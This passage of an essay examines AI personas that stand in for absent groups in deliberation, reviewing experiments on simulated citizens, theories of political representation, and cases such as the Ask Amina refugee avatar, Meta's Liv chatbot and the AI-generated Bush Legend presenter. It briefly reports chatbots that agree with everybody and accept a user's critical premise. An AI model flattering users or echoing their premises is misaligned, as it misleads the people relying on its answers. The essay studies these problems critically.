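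This was a randomised experiment, so it is better evidence of an effect on people than the Empty Chair trial. But it compared real voices with no explanation, so it can't show whether real voices work better than an invented persona like Tony. The system also still simulates opinions. Its predictions matched the interviewees' own positions on the two original proposals 82% of the time, but nobody asked the interviewees about the students' new drafts. The model picks audio clips that support its prediction, so a wrong prediction could make a real person appear to argue for a policy they oppose.

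*GroupEnvoy* (Hata, Chujo and colleagues, 2026) gave the people being represented a larger role. Three Chinese students in Japan discussed how to prevent conflicts in an international dormitory and wrote a plan. The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro to represent them in discussions among Japanese students, and instructed it to flag any guesses that went beyond what the three had said. Two of the Chinese students later checked its 30 replies. One judged that 29 matched what they had said or thought, and the other judged that 28 did.

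Nine Japanese students talked to the AI, and eight read the same material in a document. Anxiety about contact with Chinese students fell by 1.17 points on a seven-point scale in the first group and by 0.34 in the second. Neither this difference nor any other difference in how much the two groups changed was statistically significant. With 17 participants, only a very large effect would have reached significance.

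The interviews, unlike the questionnaires, showed that three of the nine students who used the AI had relied on it to consider the Chinese students' perspective for them. One recalled "thinking that GroupEnvoy would handle that for me". Students who read the document found it easier to picture the Chinese students as individuals. So even an approved and fairly accurate stand-in can reduce the effort people make to understand the absent group. Participants in the Empty Chair trial had worried about the same kind of overreliance.

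People find an AI easier to talk to in some ways. One Japanese student said that an inappropriate remark couldn't hurt an AI's feelings. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports that objections from an AI upset participants in ethics discussion groups less than objections from a person did. But these participants rated human peers higher on all three measures of contribution, and complained that the AI seemed to agree with everybody, whatever its persona.

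Some AI planning tools talk with residents instead of playing them. In *Beyond the Townhall*, Hausladen, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) gave 200 people information about a street redesign, then had them talk to one AI that answered factual questions and another that raised trade-offs and encouraged them to consider other perspectives. The experiment varied how people received the information, and a narrated video walk improved their recall more than text and pictures did. Every participant talked to the AIs, so the experiment can't show how much the conversations helped.

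### Simulating the whole assembly

Some proposals go much further than adding one AI persona to a human discussion, and would have personas debate each other so that policymakers can preview what the public would say. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at the Korean university KAIST, sets two minimum conditions for this. The personas must start with the opinions of the population they represent, and what they hear from each other must affect their conclusions.

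To test the first condition, the researchers used 640 Korean personas, spread evenly across sex, age, education and region. Each persona chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys. With GPT-6-sol, the main model, the average gap between personas and real people in the same demographic group was 29 percentage points. When averaged by question instead, the gaps for the six models ranged from 23 to 31 points.

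GPT-6-sol's estimates were wrong by an average of 31 percentage points. All of its personas, for example, preferred flexible working hours for parents to higher parental leave benefits, but only 61% of real people did. Estimating 50% for every question, without using a model, would have been more accurate. Between 51% and 70% of real respondents favoured the first position on each question, so that estimate would have been wrong by about 9 points on average.

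The test itself could have caused part of the gap. The real respondents had chosen from longer lists of options, which the researchers reduced to two. The personas also answered at a temperature of zero, which exaggerates majorities. But the gap was still 31 points when the researchers sampled answers at a temperature of 1. It was also 31 points when they used the original questionnaire, on the seven questions that could be compared.

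The personas also gave more uniform answers than real people to the original questionnaire, which asked for a first and a second choice. On three environmental questions, the researchers compared respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region. Two real people matched in this way picked the same pair of options 4% to 8% of the time, while two matched GPT-6-sol personas did so 46% to 47% of the time. An organiser who filled several seats with such personas would often be adding the same opinion again.

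The gap was 41 points with no persona and 30 with four demographic facts, but adding a full life story didn't narrow it further, leaving it at 31. The personas were also no better than chance at showing which groups supported a policy more, getting the direction right in 49 of 110 comparisons and wrong in 51, with 10 ties.

### Do the personas listen?

In the second condition, Jang and colleagues put six personas in each debate, three on either side. Each persona spoke once per round for three rounds and could read everything said so far. After every round, the personas privately chose a side again. The results looked like lively deliberation. Personas responded to each other's points, and 41% to 50% of them changed sides, depending on the model.

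The researchers then repeated the debates as *sealed monologues*, in which the same personas made the same number of speeches but each could see only its own. 39% to 44% of the personas still changed their minds, though far fewer should have if they had been persuading each other in the debates. For five of the six models, the average final split was nearly the same as before. The table gives some of the results for GPT-6-sol, as the average number of personas out of six who favoured the first position at the end. Every group started with three in favour.

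| Question | Debate | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment before economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Flood and heat protection before renewable energy | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| More childcare support before a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tougher penalties before voluntary measures | 2.50 | 1.95 |

A likely explanation is that the model has a default answer to each question and that its personas drift towards it as they produce more text. On six of the seven questions tested, groups ended with a similar balance of opinion whether they started unanimously for one position, unanimously for the other, or evenly split. Asking the personas again without any speeches changed 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers but left the groups close to an even split.

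The other speakers made some difference. For GPT-6-sol, the final count differed between a debate and the matching monologue by about a third of a persona more than it differed between two runs of the same monologue. Most of this extra difference came from the question about penalties, the only one on which the personas had been seriously divided.

A single line in the prompt had a much larger effect. When the researchers reminded each persona at the start of the debate which side it was on, the share of GPT-6-sol personas that changed sides fell from about half to almost zero. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore control how readily the simulated public changes sides, and an audience that sees only the transcript could not tell that this had been done.

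Scores for discussion quality don't detect this problem. AI judges rated the sealed monologues at least as highly as the debates for giving reasons, appealing to the common good and showing respect. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) likewise found that discussions among five AI agents scored almost as well as human ones, 2.94 against 2.98 on a scale from 0 to 4. The agents in that study's main experiment, which covered twelve citizens' assembly topics, had no personas.

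Flechtner also used the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI), which measures whether people who agree on the reasons also agree on the policies. Each participant rates a list of reasons, *C*, and ranks a list of policies, *P*. Where *ρ* is the correlation between two participants' answers and *n* is the number of pairs, the index is

$$\mathrm{DRI} = 1 - \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i<j} \left|\rho(C_i,C_j) - \rho(P_i,P_j)\right|$$

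Suppose two people's ratings of the reasons correlate at 0.7, but their policy rankings correlate at only 0.2. Their score is 1 − 2 × 0.5, or 0. If discussion raises the policy correlation to 0.6, their score rises to 0.8. They may still disagree about what to do, but their disagreement now reflects their different reasons.

The index rose by an average of 0.099 in human assemblies but by 0.029 in the AI groups, even with a prompt that spelled out how to deliberate. On some ethically contested topics, the AI groups' index fell. The AI groups started with only about a third of the diversity of views found in human groups.

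In a pilot of 60 discussions, Flechtner tried to remedy this by giving the agents different personas, built from clusters of real participants' answers. This raised diversity well above the human level but didn't improve the index. The personas came to agree more on reasons but no more on policies, whereas human participants' agreement had grown more on policies than on reasons. The pilot used only two models and three topics, so another design might still work.

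### The reactor poll

Jang and colleagues also compared their simulation with a real deliberation. In 2017, South Korea asked a panel of citizens whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Surveys recorded the panel's views before it received any information, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. For each model, the researchers built 498 personas from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents to the first survey. The table shows support for resuming construction among those who chose a side.

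| | Before information | After information | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real panel | 57% | 59% | 59% |
| GPT-6-sol | 47% | 41% | 44% |
| GPT-6-luna | 70% | 63% | 45% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43% | 39% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 29% | 34% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 51% | 35% | 37% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 89% | 61% | 43% |

All six simulations ended with a majority for halting construction, while the real panel recommended resuming it. When the researchers asked directly, the models correctly stated the real outcome. Changing the name of the plant brought no model more than 2 points closer to the panel.

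The real panel's figures look almost constant because they exclude undecided people, whose share fell from 36% to 3%. Among all panel members, support for resuming rose from about 37% to 57%, and support for halting rose from about 28% to 39%. Many citizens therefore formed an opinion during the process, and a simulation can't show this if every persona has to pick a side at the start. When the researchers allowed "I reserve judgment" as an answer, between 11% and 67% of personas initially chose it, depending on the model.

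In another test, the researchers gave each persona an argument against its current position and varied only the label saying who had made it. With GPT-6-sol, 93% of personas switched sides when the argument was labelled as their own previous statement, 75% when it had no label, 34% when it was attributed to an expert and 18% when it was attributed to another participant. The figures varied widely between models, but in every model the personas switched sides less often when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no label. This is a serious flaw in a simulated assembly, where almost every argument comes from another participant.

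Where real groups differed by more than five points in the first survey, the models ordered them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons. This was much better than on the eight policy questions, perhaps because the records included each person's party. The real panel had experts, moderators and days of discussion, whereas the personas got two short summaries. The models also ran without their step-by-step reasoning, which had improved Verasight's simulated polls. A more elaborate simulation might therefore do better, though it would lose some of the speed and low cost that make simulation attractive.

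### Surfacing arguments and representing a public

Jang and colleagues conclude that generating arguments and simulating a population are separate uses, and each needs its own kind of test. *Surfacing arguments* means using a model to find reasons a discussion has overlooked. *Representing a public* means claiming that the model's output shows what a population thinks or would decide.

The first use doesn't depend on accurate estimates of how many people hold a view. If a persona suggests that green building rules might bankrupt small firms, the students can ask an expert what the rules would cost. The claim is worth checking however many business owners believe it. To represent business owners, however, the model would have to predict accurately how many of them hold this view, how strongly they hold it, and what might change their minds. The Korean simulations got these things wrong.

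Representation looks more promising when a model starts from people's own choices. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) describes models fine-tuned on choices that Brazilian volunteers made between pairs of policies from the two main candidates' 2022 programmes. The models predicted a volunteer's other choices better than assuming that everyone supported all of their own side's proposals. Adding the predictions to a random sample of the volunteers also estimated the whole group's preferences better than the sample alone. However, the method predicts choices between policies and does not predict what people would say in a meeting.

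Flechtner criticises the Empty Chair for assuming that a persona can weigh trade-offs as a member of the missing group would, and can revise its views in response to others. This is a strong objection to giving Tony a seat and a vote. It matters less for how Fulay and Roy used Tony, because the students deliberated and the persona never had to revise its views. Flechtner also accepts that AI can support human reasoning.

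There is still little evidence that models are good at identifying arguments. In the Korean debates, GPT-6-sol personas gave an average of 2.3 distinct reasons in their first speech and 4.1 by the end, and about three quarters of them gave reasons for both sides. But the researchers had no record of the arguments that real Koreans make on these questions, so they couldn't tell which ones the personas had missed. A model could list twenty arguments about housing and leave out the one that matters most to tenants. The Chinese students who reviewed GroupEnvoy checked whether its replies were faithful, but not whether it had left out anything important.

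A useful test would be to ask an absent group for its main concerns, have a model list what it predicts they are without seeing the group's answers, and count how many of the group's concerns appear on the model's list. For the campus assembly, a few interviews with local business owners would have been enough to start.

The two uses are also hard to keep apart when a model speaks in the first person, as The Empty Chair's prompt required. An assembly can investigate the claim that "small firms may not be able to afford this," but "I can't afford this" sounds like testimony, even though there is no real business whose accounts the assembly could check. The plain list of missing points that the delegate suggested would have given the students the same claim to investigate, without implying that anyone had spoken to a business owner.

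## Whether an accurate simulation could represent a group

Tony, the invented business owner at the campus assembly, gave the students no reliable evidence about real businesses. If a model could predict exactly what every business owner near the campus would say, including in reply to the students' arguments, the assembly would know the owners' opinions without meeting any of them, and nobody could complain of caricature or flattening. If leaving the owners out would still be wrong, the reason must be something other than inaccuracy.

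No existing model accurately simulates a group. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) tested 526 personas on 72 questions using data from America in One Room, an event that surveyed Americans before and after they discussed balanced information. None of the models changed its answers the way the participants did. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) builds simulated respondents but cautions against using them in place of real surveys.

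Nobody could be sure that a model was perfect. A model that is wrong 3% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering 100 test questions without a mistake (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). That calculation also assumes that the next question resembles the last hundred, which is least likely when a decision is new and contested. So even a perfect simulation would need members of the group to check it. But that only justifies questioning some of them occasionally, which is much less than giving them a say.

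### A portrait and a representative

"Representation" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* distinguishes acting for others from portraying something as something. A lawyer represents a client in the first sense, while a painter represents a general in the second by portraying the general as a hero or a fool, and the portrait can be a good or bad likeness. Even a persona that was a perfect likeness of business owners wouldn't necessarily act for them.

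Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967) is the classic account of acting for others. Its simplest definition of "represent" is to "make present again", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* considers inadequate as it stands. Agnew and colleagues quote a fuller version, in which a representative acts in people's interest and "in a manner responsive to them". If the real owners read Tony's words and asked for a different emphasis, a representative would have to take that into account, whereas a persona would change only if whoever runs it decided to change it.

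A representative shouldn't aim to imitate the person they represent. In one of Pitkin's examples, someone attends a financial conference on behalf of Jones, who is bad with numbers. Jones would give up on the figures and probably make the wrong decision, as would an exact simulation of him, but his representative has no duty to do the same.

A defender of simulation could appeal instead to Edmund Burke, but on his view it would matter little whether a model matched a group's survey answers. On Pitkin's reading, Burke thought a group's interest was objective and didn't belong to particular people. Anyone with good judgement could therefore represent farmers without asking one. But farmers could also be mistaken about their own interest, so the answers of a model that served Burke's purpose would sometimes have to contradict theirs. Developers build personas to reproduce what people say.

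### Power, voice and credibility

*A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) defined participation as a redistribution of power to people excluded from politics and the economy. It ranks what officials called participation on eight rungs. The lowest two, manipulation and therapy, don't count as participation. Informing, consultation and placation let people hear and speak but leave the decision to officials. Only partnership, delegated power and citizen control give people real influence over the result.

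Attitude surveys are on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, consultation, and Arnstein thought that on their own they were "window-dressing". Repeated surveys, paid for from anti-poverty funds, found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds. Most of the women had answered without knowing what else they could have. Arnstein argued that they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an option. A model that predicted their answers perfectly would also have put playgrounds first. An official could have asked the model about health insurance, but would first have had to think of it as an option.

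Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education because local shops overcharged them. The residents replied that the same shops gave them credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. Both sides then agreed to drop the education programme and set up credit institutions instead. A perfectly accurate simulation of a resident, asked an open question, might have made the same point about the shops, but it could not have agreed to anything on the residents' behalf.

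Another objection is about who gets to speak. In *The Problem of Speaking for Others*, Alcoff (1991) asks whether it is ever valid to speak for people who are unlike oneself or less privileged. One example is the Canadian author Anne Cameron, who wrote in the first person as Native Canadian women. At a Montreal book fair in 1988, a group of Native Canadian writers asked her to "move over", and she agreed. They said her books were disempowering for Native authors, an objection that would hold even if everything in the books was accurate.

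In Alcoff's other opening example, President George H. W. Bush declared in 1989 that Panamanians wanted their ruler, Manuel Noriega, out of power, and he went on to plan an invasion. Bush may well have been right about what most Panamanians thought of Noriega, but they had not asked him to invade.

The philosopher Miranda Fricker named a related wrong *epistemic injustice*, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* defines as a wrong done to someone "specifically in their capacity as a knower". In the standard case, a listener believes a woman less because of a prejudice about women. *Anticipatory Epistemic Injustice* (Lee, 2021) highlights an earlier stage that Fricker also described, when nobody asks a group for its opinion because of prejudice. This stage is the closest match to replacing people with a simulation.

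But how well Fricker's concept fits depends on prejudice. If a company simulates all its customers to save money, it hasn't singled anyone out, and the concept doesn't obviously apply. It applies much better if a council interviews homeowners but simulates tenants because it assumes tenants have nothing surprising to say. The council doesn't need to be hostile to tenants to do this. Fricker notes that a group can be shut out of democracy even though no one in particular is excluding it.

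Fricker also distinguishes an informant from a source of information. A guest who mentions that it's raining is an informant, while a guest who arrives dripping wet is a source from which the host can infer the rain. A council that consults a persona uses the tenants only as sources. It gets an estimate of their likely opinion, drawn from what they and others have written, and no tenant tells it anything.

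### The argument from lost powers

Agnew and colleagues draw on both Arnstein and Pitkin. Their argument against replacing human participants has roughly four premises:

1. Participation has purposes beyond supplying data. It should make people's needs and views present, and it should give them some power over the work.
2. That power consists of particular abilities. Participants can withhold data, drop out, object, resist, help to set the agenda and report abuse to a regulator or journalist.
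3. When a model takes their place, people lose these abilities. Some pass to whoever controls the model and others disappear.
4. The loss doesn't depend on how well the model imitates people, so a better model can't make up for it.

If all four are true, replacing participants defeats the purposes of participation, however accurate the replacement.

The fourth premise is strong. A developer could give an AI agent an email account and let it report an abusive study, but it would report whatever its training led it to treat as abuse. Participants still could not decide for themselves that a study had gone too far.

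The first premise is easier to doubt. Someone who earns two dollars for rating website designs has almost no power over the company, so replacing them with a simulation takes very little away from them. Agnew and colleagues know that much participation is this shallow, but they base their premise on what participation was supposed to be. A researcher who only ever wanted ratings could reject the premise without contradiction, but this is harder for a public body that claims to be consulting people.

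The abilities in the second premise also serve different purposes. Dropping out and reporting abuse mostly protect people from the study itself, which can't harm participants if it has none. The other abilities protect people from what the study's sponsor does next. Arnstein describes neighbourhoods so tired of surveys that residents demanded a fee for interviews. They could do so only because the researchers needed them.

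Withholding data matters even more in a negotiation, where a more accurate simulation does more damage to the person simulated. Suppose a company wants to build a dam and must buy out a villager who asks for $90,000 but would accept $60,000. With a perfect simulation of the villager, the company could privately test offers until it found the lowest acceptable price. It would then offer $60,000, and the villager would lose up to $30,000 without ever having revealed that price.

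Agnew and colleagues don't rule out every simulation. They accept that some communities might gladly give up the work of participating, provided someone asks them. They also suggest that participants could help set a project's agenda and then supervise their substitutes. The Chinese students who checked GroupEnvoy's replies had a small part of that role, though they checked the replies only afterwards.

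### Trading places

Agnew and colleagues' second argument concerns understanding. When a participant rates a website two out of seven, the researcher assumes that the number reflects a preference, because it would if the researcher had chosen it. Philosophers call this assumption *intersubjectivity*, or "the possibility of trading places". Agnew and colleagues imagine an alien who wanders into the laboratory, nudges the mouse and registers a two. The researcher has no reason to add this rating to the results, since nobody knows whether the alien has preferences.

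A language model is less foreign than the alien because it learned from human text. Agnew and colleagues accept that it may support careful inferences. For example, models tend to choose the first option in a list, so a researcher might infer that perhaps shoppers do too. But they doubt that a researcher can trade places with a model to any great extent, and they warn that its fluent language makes this limit easy to forget.

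This argument is weaker than the one about power when applied to a perfect simulation. If a model's ratings had matched people's for years, a designer could reasonably use them to choose a website, just as people use a thermometer's readings without trading places with it. The argument is stronger when the researcher wants to know why people dislike the design, because the model might give a reason that people would also give but that isn't why they dislike it. A real participant can also learn what the researcher is doing and question it, whereas in a simulation only the researcher learns anything.

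### Technocratic ventriloquism

Neuman (2026) raises one of the clearest recent objections, though he or she is optimistic about AI's role in moral argument. *Justice After Identity* starts from John Rawls's idea that people would choose fair rules for society if they didn't know which position in it they would occupy. Real people can't forget who they are, but a language model has no class or race of its own and was trained on text from many kinds of people. Neuman therefore suggests that it might offer a "view from everywhere" and advise on questions of justice.

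Neuman is much more sceptical about personas. A persona may copy a group's vocabulary, match its average attitudes, or reproduce how its members weigh competing interests and disagree with each other. Only the last would justify taking the persona seriously as a simulation of the group's moral reasoning. Even then, Neuman argues, a government can't meet its duty to consult a community by asking a model what the community would say. "People possess not only opinions but political standing," and Neuman calls a simulation that stands in for them without voice or accountability "technocratic ventriloquism".

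Neuman asserts this standing more than he argues for it. Where the law requires a government to consult people, the conclusion follows almost by definition, since predicting people's answers is not the same as asking them. A surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still needs the patient's consent. Where no such duty exists, as when a firm chooses the colour of a phone, the charge of ventriloquism is much weaker.

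Another of Neuman's points applies even to a perfect simulation. Anyone who combines many voices has to decide how much each one counts, and no choice is neutral. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 170 villagers mildly favour the dam and 30, whose houses it would flood, strongly oppose it. If every villager counts equally, 85% are in favour. If villagers are weighted by their stake, and each opponent's stake is nine times as large as a supporter's, the opponents outweigh the supporters by 270 to 170. The predictions can't settle which total should decide. At a real meeting the villagers could argue about that too, but in a simulation whoever runs it chooses.

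Neuman would let policymakers use well-tested personas to anticipate objections and find arguments that everyone has neglected. The people concerned would need to be able to correct how the model represents them, contest its weighting and take part in the institutions that act on it.

### Which objections could a better model answer?

Critics of simulation often treat three different objections as one. *Inaccuracy* means the simulated persona says things the group wouldn't. *Lack of authorisation* means the group never gave the persona permission to speak for it. *Lack of accountability* means the group can't demand an explanation, correct the persona or remove it afterwards.

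Either of the last two can exist without the other. A self-appointed campaigner who lives on members' donations has no authorisation, but has to stop if the members stop donating. Someone who signs an irrevocable power of attorney has authorised an agent but lost control of them.

Even a perfectly accurate persona would fully answer only the objection that simulations are inaccurate. A model might also help a little with accountability by listing the interviews behind each statement, which would make mistakes easier to challenge. But a challenge achieves nothing unless someone has to respond to it, and that responsibility falls on the organisation that uses the persona, since punishing the model would be pointless. Training also cannot give a model authorisation to represent a group, which has to come from the group itself or from a body the group accepts.

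Townsend and Lupin point out that people sometimes gain authorisation informally, by taking on the role of spokesperson when nobody objects. A persona could in principle gain it in the same way, but silence counts as acceptance only if the group knows about the persona, and most people don't know when a company has simulated them.

### The case for simulation

Opinion polls also represent people whom nobody asked. If a poll samples 1,000 of the more than 260 million American adults, each adult has roughly a one in 260,000 chance of taking part. The respondents have no mandate from anyone else, they don't write the questions, and most people never learn that the poll happened. If that is acceptable, it's hard to see what any individual loses when an equally accurate model replaces the poll.

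This is the strongest defence of outright substitution, and it largely succeeds for a perfect model. When people only want an estimate, its accuracy matters much more than its source. But real respondents can refuse in large numbers, which a pollster will notice, and they can reveal that a question makes no sense. The defence also applies only to decisions for which a real poll would be enough, and a poll may not be enough to decide whether to flood a village.

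Advocates and politicians are often outsiders too. *Philosopher Wendy Salkin tackles the ethics of speaking for others* (Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences) is an interview with Salkin, who studies people who speak for a group without being elected and cites Kim Kardashian's work on behalf of prisoners. In a talk reported by the Clayman Institute, Salkin asked why those who speak for us should be anything like us. Relying on insiders can also cause problems. The Hannah Arendt Center's *The Standpoint Epistemology Trap* quotes the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò's argument that deferring to marginalised people by default can work against their groups' interests, especially in elite settings. For example, a tenant who gets a seat on a housing board may be very unlike other tenants.

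So a persona can't be ruled out just because it isn't a member of the group. But Salkin already worries about human advocates for another reason: "One cannot, after all, impeach the unelected." They can misdescribe a group or pursue their own agenda, and its members have little recourse. Members can at least confront an advocate, who may feel ashamed or change course. The comparison with human advocates therefore supports using a persona as one more voice, which everyone present can discount. It would support replacing members with a persona only if the group controlled it. A tenants' association might, for example, write its own persona, send it to meetings that no member can attend, and withdraw it when it gets something wrong.

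Some people can't safely speak for themselves. Salkin mentions undocumented Americans, who risk deportation, and scholars in repressive countries, who risk prison. Salkin argues that outsiders may even owe such groups help in being heard. In research, protecting people can also be a reason to simulate them. Agnew and colleagues concede that inaccuracy alone doesn't defeat this reason, since a researcher might think the protection worth the errors. Testing a message for suicidal people on simulated personas first, and dropping the versions that go badly wrong, could spare real people some harm.

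This defence can justify substitution at a dangerous stage of a project, or where no member of a group could take part without serious risk. But an outsider who speaks for undocumented workers can meet them in private and ask what they want said, while a model can draw only on what someone has written down, and frightened people write less. Lee describes how fear and shame lead people to withhold or reshape what they know, so a model would probably be least reliable about the people the defence is meant to protect.

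People are also too quick to decide that someone can't take part. Noah McSweeney, a guest on Philosophy Talk's *Who Speaks For You?*, has apraxia, and his spoken words don't always match what he wants to say. He types instead, which takes time, and he finds that people are eager to speak for him. Replacing him with a persona in a meeting would only save the other participants from waiting. Using a persona is easier to defend for people who really can't answer, such as future generations. It doesn't displace them, but there is nobody to check it against, so "accurate" has no clear meaning.

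The last defence is that an imperfect reminder of a group's concerns may be better than silence. Some feminists responded to the problem of speaking for others by resolving to speak only for themselves. Critics objected that staying silent about other people can also exclude them. If no tenant is coming to a housing meeting, a persona that mentions damp may be the only reason anyone discusses it.

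This is a good argument for using a persona as a supplement, and it doesn't require a perfect model. It can't justify substitution, because it assumes the group is already absent, and an organiser who chose a persona over an invitation would have caused that absence. The audience also has to stay aware that someone is missing, which is hard to guarantee because some of the students who used GroupEnvoy left the thinking about the absent group to the AI. Often the group could have contributed directly. Business owners near the campus, for example, could have come to the assembly, or at least answered an email.

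## Cases in which groups had no control over how they were depicted

After the campus trial, Fulay and Roy warned that people may have no control over a persona that depicts them. Only a few students ever met Tony, but since 2023 a technology company, a research institute and many individuals have put similar characters in front of the public. Control over such a character has at least five parts:

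- *Consent*: the group agrees to the character before anyone uses it.
- *Authorship*: members decide what the character is like and what it says.
- *Correction*: members can get a false or insulting statement changed.
- *Withdrawal*: members can put an end to the character.
- *A share of the proceeds*: members receive some of the money it earns.

### Approval after the fact

In May 2025, a research centre at the United Nations University published a test of Ask Amina, a video avatar that plays a middle-aged Sudanese refugee in Metche, an overcrowded camp in Chad. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) suggests that aid workers could question Amina to find out quickly what refugees need, for example to make a case to donors. Albrecht's team included university students and a former member of Médecins Sans Frontières, but the acknowledgements don't identify anyone as a refugee.

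An AI agent collected dozens of surveys and reports about refugees, along with folklore, local news, social media posts and discussions from diaspora forums. When a visitor asks a question, the system finds relevant passages and a language model writes a reply in the first person as Amina. Refugees supplied some of this material, but a mother who answered a survey on nutrition is unlikely to have agreed to let her answers be used to create a character.

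In 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, the avatar Amina told a reporter about fleeing the city of Al Junaynah in June 2023 and trying to keep her children safe. Albrecht reports that Amina answered 16 of 20 survey questions correctly. But an answer counted as correct if it matched the most common answer among real refugees, which favors flattening the differences among them. In the surveys, 58% had borrowed money, 57% of households had fled mainly because of insecurity, and 64% had family still in Sudan. Amina gave the majority answer to all three questions. If the answers are independent, only about a fifth of real refugees would give all three majority answers.

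Two of the four wrong answers concerned schooling. Amina said she had gone to school, but 77% of the women surveyed had received no education. She also said her children had attended school in Sudan in 2023, but children in 54% of households had not. An aid worker who relied on these answers might print leaflets that most of the women couldn't read.

Albrecht also had Amina talk to Abdalla, a simulated commander in the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group that many of these refugees had fled. When Abdalla called for more aid, Amina replied, "It's encouraging to see someone in his position advocating for these changes". Amina added that he should act on his words, and later brought up the suffering of innocent people. Albrecht sees "surprising points of agreement" here. However, both characters ran on the same commercial avatar service, which uses OpenAI's models, so the agreement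 may have come from one model writing both sides. A real survivor might have refused to speak to such a commander.

Even the recorded objections to Amina, an AI-created refugee, came from people speaking on refugees' behalf. They were aid workers, mediators and development experts at a workshop described in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action* (Albrecht, 2025). One asked why anyone would present refugees as AI creations when millions of them could tell their own stories.

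Albrecht published these objections and wrote that personas should complement human contact, although the original paper had allowed them to replace older methods in some dangerous situations. That paper also recommended that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review Amina and be able to approve or modify the character. The later post added the power to reject it. Refugees would then be able to consent to the character, correct it or withdraw it, which is more than any other maker in these cases offered people outside the project. But the public could already talk to Amina when Albrecht proposed this.

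Albrecht's best argument for such characters is that simulated answers may be better than none when a survey is impossible, such as during an epidemic. Amina is a poor example of this because aid organisations had already surveyed Sudanese refugees in Chad, and the accuracy test depended on the refugees' answers.

### A chatbot's confession

Liv was one of 28 AI characters that Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, launched in 2023. Liv's profile described the character as a "proud Black queer momma of two". The characters drew renewed attention in late December 2024, when a Meta executive told the *Financial Times* that AI characters would eventually exist on its platforms much as human accounts do.

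Karen Attiah, a Black columnist at *The Washington Post*, then asked Liv how it celebrated its African American heritage. Liv's reply mentioned Juneteenth, Kwanzaa, and a mother famous for fried chicken and collard greens, according to Attiah's column *I talked to Meta's Black AI character. Here's what she told me* (quoted in Althouse, 2025). Liv had claimed to be Italian American when talking to a white friend of Attiah's. Attiah found both Liv's programming and its existence unsettling, according to NPR's *Why critics say Meta's chatbot is 'digital blackface'* (2025).

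When Attiah asked who had made it, Liv listed ten white men, one white woman and one Asian man. This is weak evidence about Meta's team, because a language model has no memory of its own development and can answer reliably only if the facts are in its prompt or training data. Another Meta character, a retired Harlem businessman called Grandpa Brian, told a CNN journalist that its life story came from a real man and 99 other people, then said the biography was entirely fictional. Meta confirmed none of this, so it is unknown whether any Black queer woman worked on Liv.

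Liv also wrote, "My existence currently perpetuates harm", but Attiah had just asked why people should engage with a character whose whole concept was "inaccurate and disrespectful", and chatbots tend to accept a user's premise. *Meta AI accounts turn on the company that created them* (Ma, 2025) quotes the two chatbots at length about their flaws but quotes no Black person directly, which makes Liv, a simulated Black woman, a main source of criticism of simulated Black women.

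Meta deleted Liv and the other 27 profiles on 3 January 2025. Axios' *Meta deletes 2023 AI-generated profiles after uproar* (2025) quotes a Meta spokesperson, who said that a bug had stopped people from blocking the accounts and that Meta was removing them to fix it. The outcry probably played a part, since the profiles had been up for more than a year. But Meta did not admit any fault in how it had depicted a Black queer woman, and its critics gained no say in how it would design future characters.

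### Answering critics through the character

Keagan Mason, a content creator in New Zealand, uses AI to generate Jarren, a character who looks like an Aboriginal man and presents videos about Australian wildlife, often in body paint and with didgeridoo music. Mason has published the videos under the name Bush Legend since December 2025. The accounts soon had more than 200,000 followers across three platforms, and many of them believed Jarren was real, according to Te Ao Māori News' *No Mob, No Country* (2026). Neither Mason nor the press reports mention any Aboriginal collaborator.

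Tamika Worrell, who teaches critical Indigenous studies at Macquarie University, called Jarren, the AI-generated TikTok character known as "Bush Legend", culturally offensive and "completely devoid of cultural or community accountability". Terri Janke, a Wuthathi, Yadhaigana and Meriam lawyer, has pointed out that AI has no kinship or cultural obligations, and so can't respect rules about who may share a particular story or image. An Indigenous writer found comments that praised Jarren while denigrating all other Indigenous people, as described in Live Science's *Indigenous TikTok star 'Bush Legend' is actually AI-generated*.

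In a statement reported in Te Ao Māori News' *Man behind 'digital blackface' controversy revealed as living in NZ* (2026), Mason defended the project, saying it was about wildlife and did not speak for any cultural group. Facts about snakes belong to nobody, but body paint adds nothing to them unless viewers take it as a sign that the presenter knows the land. Novelists often invent characters from groups other than their own, but a novel has its author's name on the cover, whereas many viewers thought Jarren was a real man.

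Mason also made videos in which Jarren replied to the complaints. "I'm not here to represent any culture or group," the character told viewers, and suggested that anyone who disliked the videos should "scroll and move on". Viewers who thought Jarren was real therefore saw an Aboriginal man dismissing Aboriginal people's objections.

Critics had trouble even telling viewers that Jarren was AI-generated. Guenzler (2026), in *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'*, confirmed that filters on the pages deleted comments saying the videos were AI-generated. Guenzler also found no AI label on the Facebook and Instagram videos, although the pages described them as "digitally created" and Mason says he always labelled them clearly. In one video, Jarren denied asking anyone for money, while Mason was inviting followers to subscribe for $2.99 a month.

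### How many such characters are there?

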